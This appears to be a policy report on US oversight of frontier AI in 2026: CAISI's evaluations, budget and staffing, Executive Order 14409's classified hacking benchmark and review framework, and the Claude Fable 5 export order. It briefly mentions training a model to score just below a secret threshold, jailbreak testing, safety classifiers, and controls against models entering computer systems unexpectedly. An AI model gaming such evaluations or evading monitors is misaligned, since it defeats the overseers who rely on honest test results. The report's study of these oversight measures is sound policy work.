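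TRAINS gives a very small office access to people who understand pathogens, reactors and military networks. Those people also have other jobs, and NIST has not published how much time they give. Membership does not guarantee access to a particular model. In April, CISA was still waiting for Mythos Preview after 17 months in the group.

### What is known of the evaluations

CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if all of them took place between the first agreements in August 2024 and NIST's announcement in May 2026. NIST did not name the models, say how long the tests took or mention any launch that changed as a result. The total could include both month-long examinations and quick checks, so it is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was.

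CAISI and Britain's AISI found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies later described the improvements they made in response, according to NIST. AISI's recent work has been more visible than CAISI's. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

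The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment of the model 22 days later and published it nine days after that, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment covered general ability, hacking, safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and that its safeguards allowed it to help write exploits.

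The second review was much faster. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. They were able to do so because they tested only hacking and ran just a few tests. In one, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Another was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step company network that AISI had used on Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

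Two institutes working together can roughly assess one danger in a week. CAISI took about three weeks to complete a broader assessment of GLM-5.2, which it could start only once the model was public. The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 would fit a review of that length and leave the developer about a week to respond, but it would leave little room for a second review after major changes.

### Money, staff and pay

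Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so the Institute for Progress puts its working budget at about $15 million. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, counts $30 million in total since 2024.

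AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives a ratio of eight to one because it leaves out the loan. The British institute spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year and has well over 60 people. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

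More money alone would not solve the hiring problem. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Agencies can add bonuses, but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. A recruit from one of those companies may also have to sell most of their shares in the industry, which can cost them more than the pay cut. CAISI also requires staff to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

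Despite this, CAISI has attracted good people. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, as its head of AI safety. Some researchers evidently accept a large pay cut to do this work. In December 2025, NIST invited applications from engineers, biologists and security experts on its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page. By the end of September 2026, the careers page listed six teams, including the cyber team and the one that tests models before release, all marked as not hiring.

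### The disruptions of 2026

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Anthropic began giving out Mythos Preview the same month, so CAISI changed directors just as the rest of the government needed its advice.

Chris Fall took over CAISI and stayed for about three months. Fall's resignation became public on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. During Fall's tenure, the administration withdrew Claude Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI tested models but had little influence on either decision.

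In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser (Budd, 2026). The letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report whose headline linked the change to growing national-security concerns. It also cites Executive Order 14409, signed a week before that report, which classified the government's tests of models' hacking ability and let the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

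One reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on a model with its safeguards removed could show criminals which model to jailbreak and for what purpose. Senator Budd accepted that the NSA had an important role, but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. The senator argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's methods, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

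ABC News's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes the two July assessments and one of GLM-5.3, a model released in August. The centre also issued guidance in October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But all the model assessments listed since June are of Chinese models, so the public can read the American government's view of Moonshot's safeguards but not of OpenAI's.

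The administration could publish more about American models without giving much help to attackers. The Kimi K3 assessment already gives the average score of the best American models without naming them. CAISI could likewise publish a score and a date for each release while keeping the methods and working exploits secret.

The November report also raised a question about independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Officially, the centre still reports to the director of NIST. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force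 and asked a council of science advisers for a report on risks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the new force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

Both outcomes are possible, and the claim itself rests on two anonymous sources. The halt to publishing makes the arrangement more worrying. If someone in the White House toned down a finding about an American model, mostly government employees and the company concerned would be able to notice, and the company would have no reason to complain. AISI tests many of the same models and does publish, so it provides a partial check from abroad.

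### How many reviews would run at once

If every new frontier model went through a government review before release, the average number of reviews under way at any time would equal the number of models per year times the length of each review in days, divided by 365. With 30 models a year and 30-day reviews, that is 900 / 365, or about 2.5.

Thirty models a year is close to the current pace. The 17 launches counted earlier in the release calendar equal a rate of 29 a year from only three companies, while CAISI has agreements with five companies and also tests Chinese models.

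An office staffed for the average number of reviews would often be overloaded, because launches are unevenly spaced. If launches are independent of each other, the number of reviews under way follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting unconnected events. Three or more reviews would then be under way at once 45% of the time, and five or more about 10% of the time, or 38 days a year.

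In practice, launches cluster, as the five in November did, because companies respond to their rivals and schedule around the same customer budgets and trade events. Suppose instead that the 30 models arrive in ten independent groups of three. The office still averages 2.5 reviews at a time, but it has six or more at once 20% of the time, compared with 4% if each model launched independently.

CAISI has not published how many people work on each review, so any estimate of the staff it needs is partly guesswork. This estimate assumes a team of six, with two people for hacking, two for chemistry and biology, one for safeguards, and one to run the software and write up the results. It also assumes that they spend two-thirds of their time on reviews and the rest on leave, training and building new tests. CAISI would then need nine technical employees for each review it runs at the same time.

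The costs below follow the Institute for Progress's method. It allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads such as benefits and offices, and adds about 30% for other overheads, contracts and computing. The institute suggests one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and the table assumes one for every eight.

| Case, with 30-day reviews | Average under way | Reviews staffed for | Share of time this is enough | Technical staff | Yearly cost |
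|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models a year, independent | 1.5 | 3 | 94% | 27 | $14 million |
| 30 models a year, independent | 2.5 | 4 | 90% | 36 | $18 million |
| 30 models a year, in groups of three | 2.5 | 6 | 95% | 54 | $28 million |

The first row covers only the companies' most capable models, which came out at a rate of about 18 a year between June and November. Reviewing those alone would take roughly all of CAISI's current staff and budget, leaving nobody for Chinese models, standards or the rest of the seventeen tasks. Reviewing all 30 would need more people than CAISI has, even if launches were spread out.

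The six-person team is the weakest assumption. If three people are enough, all the staff numbers halve, and CAISI could manage the middle case with 18. As a rough check, the two evaluations a month that CAISI averaged up to May would have occupied about 18 people, at nine employees per simultaneous review. An office of 20 to 30 could just about have done that, so the assumption isn't wildly wrong, but many of the 40 evaluations were probably smaller than the ones assumed here.

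CAISI's assessment team is building software to run large sets of tests quickly, which will automate part of the work. Running the tests needs few people, but interpreting the results takes longer. The Institute for Progress points out that testers have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, found a shortcut or failed because the question was faulty. Better AI tools could speed up this reading, though CAISI would then have to check the tools.

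The cost estimates may be too low. CAISI's current budget is $500,000 to $750,000 per employee, because testing uses a lot of computing power. At that rate, the middle case would cost $20 million to $30 million.

A shorter testing window wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of staff CAISI needs. To run the same tests in half the time, it would have to put twice as many people on each model. It needs fewer staff only if it tests less, as it did with Kimi K3. Testing less may be sensible for a cheaper version of a model that CAISI has already examined, but it is riskier for a company's new best model. CAISI has no power to make a company wait when too many models arrive at once, so it would probably test each one less thoroughly.

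### Proposals to enlarge the centre

CAISI exists at the discretion of the executive branch, and a Commerce secretary could reorganise it again. Several proposals would give it a basis in law, more money or both.

| Proposal | Money per year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | puts present duties into law |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | faster testing of frontier and Chinese models |
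| Institute for Progress | $26 million or $84 million | a basic centre, or one that can do all its tasks |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | mandate in law, faster hiring |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million | moves CAISI out of NIST; licensed auditors |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | secure computing, emergency role |

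The AI Security and Innovation Act has got furthest in Congress. The House Science Committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reported that some lawmakers wanted funding closer to $100 million, but a House rule kept the bill below a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the bill to let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A law would at least make it harder for an administration to close the centre quietly, which might reassure people considering leaving a well-paid job to join it. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.

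The $100 million figure comes from the draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on 4 June that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. Most Democrats found that provision too broad, and Transformer judged that it had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Even if the draft passed, it would only authorise Congress to provide up to $100 million, and providing the money would require a separate vote.

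That draft would do more than the others to reduce CAISI's workload. CAISI would license private organisations to audit models, and frontier companies would have to use one. CAISI could then concentrate on the tests that need secret information. But companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, and CAISI would need staff to check that the auditors were competent and independent of their clients.

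The Institute for Progress gives the clearest account of what different budgets would pay for. With $26 million, the centre would run basic tests for hacking, biological and other serious risks, and drop many secondary tasks. The $84 million budget includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field. On these estimates, developing tests costs more than running them, a point the staffing table above mostly leaves out. The president's request of $27 million is close to the smaller budget, but officials prepared it before Mythos Preview appeared.

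The institute also lists money that the administration could use without a new law. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories and considerable freedom in spending about 70% of it. Moving 1% of the total to CAISI would give it $11 million, more than its entire 2026 appropriation. The short-term obstacle is therefore at least partly one of priorities, although other NIST programmes would lose that money.

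The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to act as a team of technical experts for the whole government and as the "front door" for companies that need something from it. Its proposal gives more attention to hiring than the others do. It would give CAISI first choice of recruits from a federal technology fellowship and have it use hiring routes that avoid the usual ranking rules. It also describes an existing power to pay people in critical posts more than the $250,600 limit. Using that power might help a small office more than another $10 million would if the limit kept it from hiring the people it wants. The proposal comes from Trump's side of politics and the institute that became CAISI came from Biden's, so support for a larger centre is less partisan than the fight over its directors suggests.

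The most ambitious plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It would give the centre 80 to 150 technical staff, a direct line to the president in an emergency, and a small, heavily protected computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, so the government has to run the model itself, which gives foreign intelligence services another place to steal it from. Developers have good reason to withhold their weights until such a facility exists. The federation estimates that it would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than a company uses for training.

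None of these proposals would let CAISI stop a launch. The federation suggests only that the White House study whether the centre needs powers to demand information or access to models. The other plans rely on companies continuing to cooperate, as the five with agreements have done so far. A larger centre would give companies more reason to cooperate, because it could return useful results within days. It would not help much if a company refused or launched before the tests were finished.

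Under the federation's timetable, the centre would recruit most of its technical staff 12 to 18 months after work begins. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept up their 2026 pace, they would launch another 29 to 43 models before all of those staff had started.

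## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished testing framework

CAISI has the skills to test frontier models but too few people. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the deciding role on hacking capabilities to a much larger agency, the NSA. The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it deals with defending government networks and essential services, partly through the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a way of testing the new models most capable of hacking before outside organisations get access. The agencies finished on time, but the administration did not publish the result, so most of what the public knows about it comes from leaks.

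### What section 3 provides

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for section 3. They must consult the White House and NIST, but the text does not mention CAISI, NIST's own testing centre.

The agencies' first task is to set up a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. They also set the threshold a model must exceed to be eligible for designation as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether to designate a model after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning how far it exceeded the threshold.

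The order doesn't define a covered model any further, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside section 3. Officials also have to decide whether the threshold should rise over time. If it stays where it was in August 2026, ordinary models will soon pass it and the NSA will have far more models to review. If it rises with the frontier, the NSA will stop reviewing models it would have thought dangerous a year earlier, which is safe only if defenders have caught up by then. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), points out that the agencies must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, and presumes they will update it as models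 improve.

The second task is to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use the model early. The framework must also protect the developer's secrets, including from insiders who might use their authorised access to leak or steal the model.

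Under its closing provision, section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the executive order, when its export order took Claude Fable 5 off the market. Section 5 also provides that the executive order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that believed officials had made the voluntary review compulsory would need some other legal ground to sue.

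Officials can also pressure companies without ordering them to do anything. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists federal contracts, research funding and classified work among the government's sources of leverage. A company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has good reason to take part, even if the order allows it to decline.

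### Thirty days before which release?

The 30 days in the order run before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as Cooley and the Congressional Research Service correctly report. The word "other" suggests that the order's drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner, ahead of the banks, utilities and security firms. Many reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before a model's public release, including O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Associated Press, June 2026) and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (*Fortune*, August 2026).

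Suppose a developer plans to launch a covered model on 1 June 2027 and to give it to trusted partners two weeks earlier.

| Date (2027) | Order's text: 30 days before partners | Common report: 30 days before the public |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | government gets the model | – |
| 2 May | review has run for 14 days | government gets the model |
| 18 May | review ends; partners get the model | partners get the model; review has run for 16 days |
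| 1 June | public launch | review ends; public launch |

As the order is worded, the government gets the model 30 days before any partner and 44 days before the public. If the 30 days ran before public release instead, the government would get it only 16 days before partners. The extra two weeks matter because partners may get a version with fewer safeguards, as they did with Mythos Preview, and the partner release would then be the first time the model's full hacking ability leaves the company.

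If the partner stage were longer, officials would have no head start. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners 63 days before the public launch of Fable 5. A 30-day window before that launch would have opened on 10 May, 33 days after partners began using a closely related model.

The earlier start is a greater burden on developers. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were each their developer's best public model for 69 to 84 days, and 44 days is more than half of even the longest of those periods.

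Thirty days is also a maximum, although summaries often shorten "up to 30 days" to "30 days". A developer that offered the government three days would still be acting within the order. The order gives no date to count back from when a model goes straight to the public, as most models launched in 2026 appear to have done. Officials could count back from the public launch or press the developer to add a partner stage. The order is also unclear on whether an ordinary trial with selected customers, which many developers run before a launch, counts as a release to trusted partners.

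### The draft Trump rejected in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. According to LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, it was almost identical to the final order but gave the government a 90-day window. None of the three models just mentioned remained its developer's best for that long, so a company that gave officials the full 90 days could have had a successor ready before they finished with the original.

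The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* called the signed order "substantially narrower" than the draft. The two descriptions may not conflict, since cutting the window by two-thirds is a big change even if nothing else changed.

LaCasse, citing Politico, reports that Trump abruptly rejected the draft after speaking to David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March. Politico's anonymous sources described three camps in the administration. Sacks put innovation first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, which he feared foreign adversaries could use as weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models. The signed order is closest to Wiles and Bessent's position. Anthropic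 called it an important step, and Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right".

### What reporters have learned about the August framework

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and its staff briefed companies the next day, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Shortly before the briefing, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. The Fortune and Semafor reports can both be true if the final version differed from the draft.

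The White House granted at least one of the three companies' requests, agreeing to let them continue A/B testing during development without government interference, Campus Technology reports. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The exemption makes sense for small adjustments, but if it also covers tests of a new model on the public, some users could get the model before the government has finished reviewing it. Nobody has reported which tests the exemption covers.

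Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, based on unnamed people who knew about the meetings. The table compares that account with the order.

| Point | Order of 2 June | August framework, as reported by Axios | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | those that pass a classified hacking threshold | closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | what either phrase means |
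| Version tested | models "under development" can be assessed | as close to public release as possible | what happens after a late change |
| Security | protection against leaks, theft and insiders | high-security storage and detailed access logs | who runs the storage |
| Reviewers | NSA director designates covered models | officials from several bodies | who settles disagreements |
| Company's own use | not mentioned | "employees would be limited" in using the model | which employees, and how far |
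| Open-weight models | not mentioned | excluded, with no restrictions after release | whether a developer may submit one anyway |
| Trusted partners | chosen by developers and government together | no criteria reported | names, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The phrase "national security risks" could make the framework broader than the order by including biological weapons as well as hacking, or it could just restate the hacking threshold. A source who knew about the briefing confirmed to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that officials had not clearly defined either of the main terms.

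Asking for near-final models makes the test results more useful, but the review then can't run alongside the last weeks of engineering, so it is more likely to delay the launch. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that developers also want to know early whether a model will be covered, so they can plan the launch. But an early version might score below the threshold and the finished one above it. The NSA could give a provisional answer early and confirm it later, but no report describes such a step.

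The limit on employees' access is the hardest item to interpret because Axios' wording allows two readings. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could make little or no use of the model during the review. This would extend oversight to the weeks when companies use unreleased models internally, which most proposals miss because they begin at release. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. But the limit would also hamper developers, who use their best models to write code and do research, and who discover some faults through staff use. Alternatively, the limit may apply only to the copy in secure storage, which would fit the order's concern with insiders and barely affect the company.

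Excluding open-weight models seems like the wrong choice if the aim is to reduce risk, because testing before release matters more for models that nobody can recall afterwards. But there are practical reasons to exclude them. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to give unreleased models to the NSA. CAISI can still test those models once their developers make them available, as it did with Kimi K3.

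Politics may also have mattered. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that Nvidia took part in the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the text but doesn't establish that he did.

### The argument over secrecy

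There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Campus Technology points out that criminals could use a detailed public benchmark to evaluate and improve their own tools. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to score just below the threshold.

This case is much weaker for the rest of the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the voluntary framework, as Axios noted in August. Asked about this, a White House official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The official claimed discretion to withhold the details but gave no reason for doing so. Some of the unclassified details probably should stay private, such as where the government keeps the models, because the Congressional Research Service warns that a federal collection of sensitive model data could attract attackers. It is harder to see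 how an attacker would gain from knowing how a developer can challenge a designation, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner.

Smaller developers worry about competition. Nolan's source told her that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. Companies that weren't there have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they haven't seen. Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. It spares them a review, which is useful to a company trying to catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval and distrust open models because they had no chance to earn it. Campus Technology adds that large developers already have the security teams and government contacts that a classified review requires.

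Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules for advanced AI, objected to keeping the framework from the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote, as Nolan reports. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had produced. The two would disagree about almost any AI law, but publishing the framework would let the non-profit check whether the rules protect anyone and let Thierer check whether officials apply them evenly.

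Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not regulate such important technology through "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reports. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that outsiders can neither judge the benchmarks nor see who helped to shape the framework. Tech Policy Press compared the order with the review of drugs, vehicles and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts and journalists can later examine. The comparison is fair for procedures but works less well for the tests, because details of the AI tests, unlike those of a car's brake test, could help someone attack a power station.

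On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it decides that a model is a national security risk, which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

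The framework remained unpublished despite the pressure. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that by 3 September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the secrecy of the testing, amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

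### Outside assessors and published criteria for partners

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) offers a detailed plan for fixing the framework and identifies two weaknesses in it. The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners.

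To fix the first problem, the federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-government laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The federation names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a security centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, staff with relevant experience and working relationships with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan is based on FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before the government authorises them.

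The federation accepts that another step would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and facilities. Time may be the harder constraint, because a review as broad as CAISI's of GLM-5.2 would take most of the 30 days and the NSA would still have to make its decision afterwards.

The assessors would also be less independent than the proposal suggests. They have no financial tie to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the Defense Department pays them, and the NSA is part of that department. They could catch technical mistakes in the NSA's benchmark but would be less able to resist pressure from the department for a particular result.

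Under the second part of the plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Early access to a model like Mythos helps organisations find flaws and gives them a commercial advantage, and the order gives the government a say in who gets it, as the legal site Mondaq points out. The order has developers and officials "collaborate" on the choice but doesn't specify what happens when they disagree. In practice, the government has had more influence. Anthropic added companies to Project Glasswing only after weeks of discussion with officials, and in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration.

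Without criteria, a rejected hospital can't tell whether its security was too weak, officials ran out of time or it lacked the right connections. Published criteria would help most if they addressed a conflict within the order. Section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, but these organisations have some of the weakest defences in the country and would find it hard to keep a dangerous model safe. The criteria could let a security company run the model for them, which would require rules for that company as well.

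### The autumn releases

The government reviewed several models before the framework existed. In early August, Forlini mentioned the government's work with Anthropic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its work with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and Google's offer of early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google disclosed on 21 July. Semafor reported that the framework was likely to resemble these existing reviews.

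No comparable account seems to have emerged for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. There was enough time to review them, since a full 30-day window ending at launch would have opened on 13 September for Gemini 4 Argon, 10 October for Fable 5.2 and 18 October for GPT-6.2 Astra, all well after the framework was complete. But none of these launches had an announced first stage for trusted partners, and outsiders can't tell why. The NSA may have decided the models weren't covered, or it may have reviewed them and agreed to an immediate launch. A partner stage may have taken place in private, or a developer may have declined to take part.

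At least one of these models probably meets the threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor. A threshold that excluded such a model would fail to address most of the concerns behind the order. Google limited its defensive-security version of Gemini 4 Carbon to approved customers, and Anthropic vets security professionals who want looser safeguards. Both arrangements resemble a trusted-partner stage, but the companies announced them as commercial programmes, and neither is evidence that the NSA was involved.

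If the government did test GPT-6.2 Astra, it probably didn't have the final version for a full month, because OpenAI was still improving the model shortly before launch.

The uncertainty is itself a problem for customers. A bank deciding whether to install one of these models would want to know whether the government had tested it. Campus Technology observes that customers can't find out which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass. Developers could at least publish the dates the government had access and the version it tested, if the framework's confidentiality rules allow it.

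### What Clayton's task force is to deliver

In October the White House began a broader review of the government's role in AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027.

The task force's main product is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, with recommendations on what the federal government should and shouldn't do. The *Wall Street Journal* outlined the plan on 3 October, and 鲍 summarised it in Chinese in *AI沙皇”人选定了*. The task force is to review existing law and possible legislation, and examine how the government handles warnings about data breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It is meant to work with companies on risks without replacing the industry's own controls.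 After the report, it may continue or pass its work to other agencies. An AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), described preventing overregulation as one of the task force's aims, so a recommendation for compulsory testing seems unlikely.

The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold lists its subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". That scope is much wider than section 3 of the order, which deals only with hacking. Sacks, whose objections helped to defeat the 90-day draft, co-chairs the council that will write the report.

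*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the three vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about incidents. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary in practice. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

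The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the six companies that had signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, had not signed it. The table combines the dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, with the task force's own deadline.

| Date | Who | What is due |
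|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | each company | an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | each company | minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | each company | a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim, not a firm commitment) |
| 12 February 2027 | the task force | its report on AI's risks and the government's role |

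The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That makes them relevant to the summer's break-ins, which the order's review of finished models would not have prevented. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the commitments set no date for finishing the audit. The companies' minimum standards are due 12 days before the task force reports, so the companies will have written their own rules before the task force recommends what the government should require. The deliverables that officials have announced do not include publishing the August framework.

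## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn by export order after launch

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version for selected security teams. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

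The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from the 26 June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Notice beforehand | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on sale; Mythos 5 goes to Glasswing members | several notices to the government, according to Anthropic's side | US government, AISI and private testers try to break the safeguards |
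| 12 June | order arrives at 5:21 pm; both models offline by about 10 pm | a phone call at 1 pm, according to Anthropic's side | a report by Amazon; unpublished government tests |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts Mythos 5 for listed US organisations | two weeks of talks | Commerce review of "diversion risks" |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | further talks | CAISI tests the old and new safeguards |
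| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | one day's public notice | no further tests announced |

### What the government knew before the launch

The safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 depend mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and send some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on safeguards against hacking. It also set the classifiers to let through only requests that looked clearly safe, which meant they caught many harmless ones.

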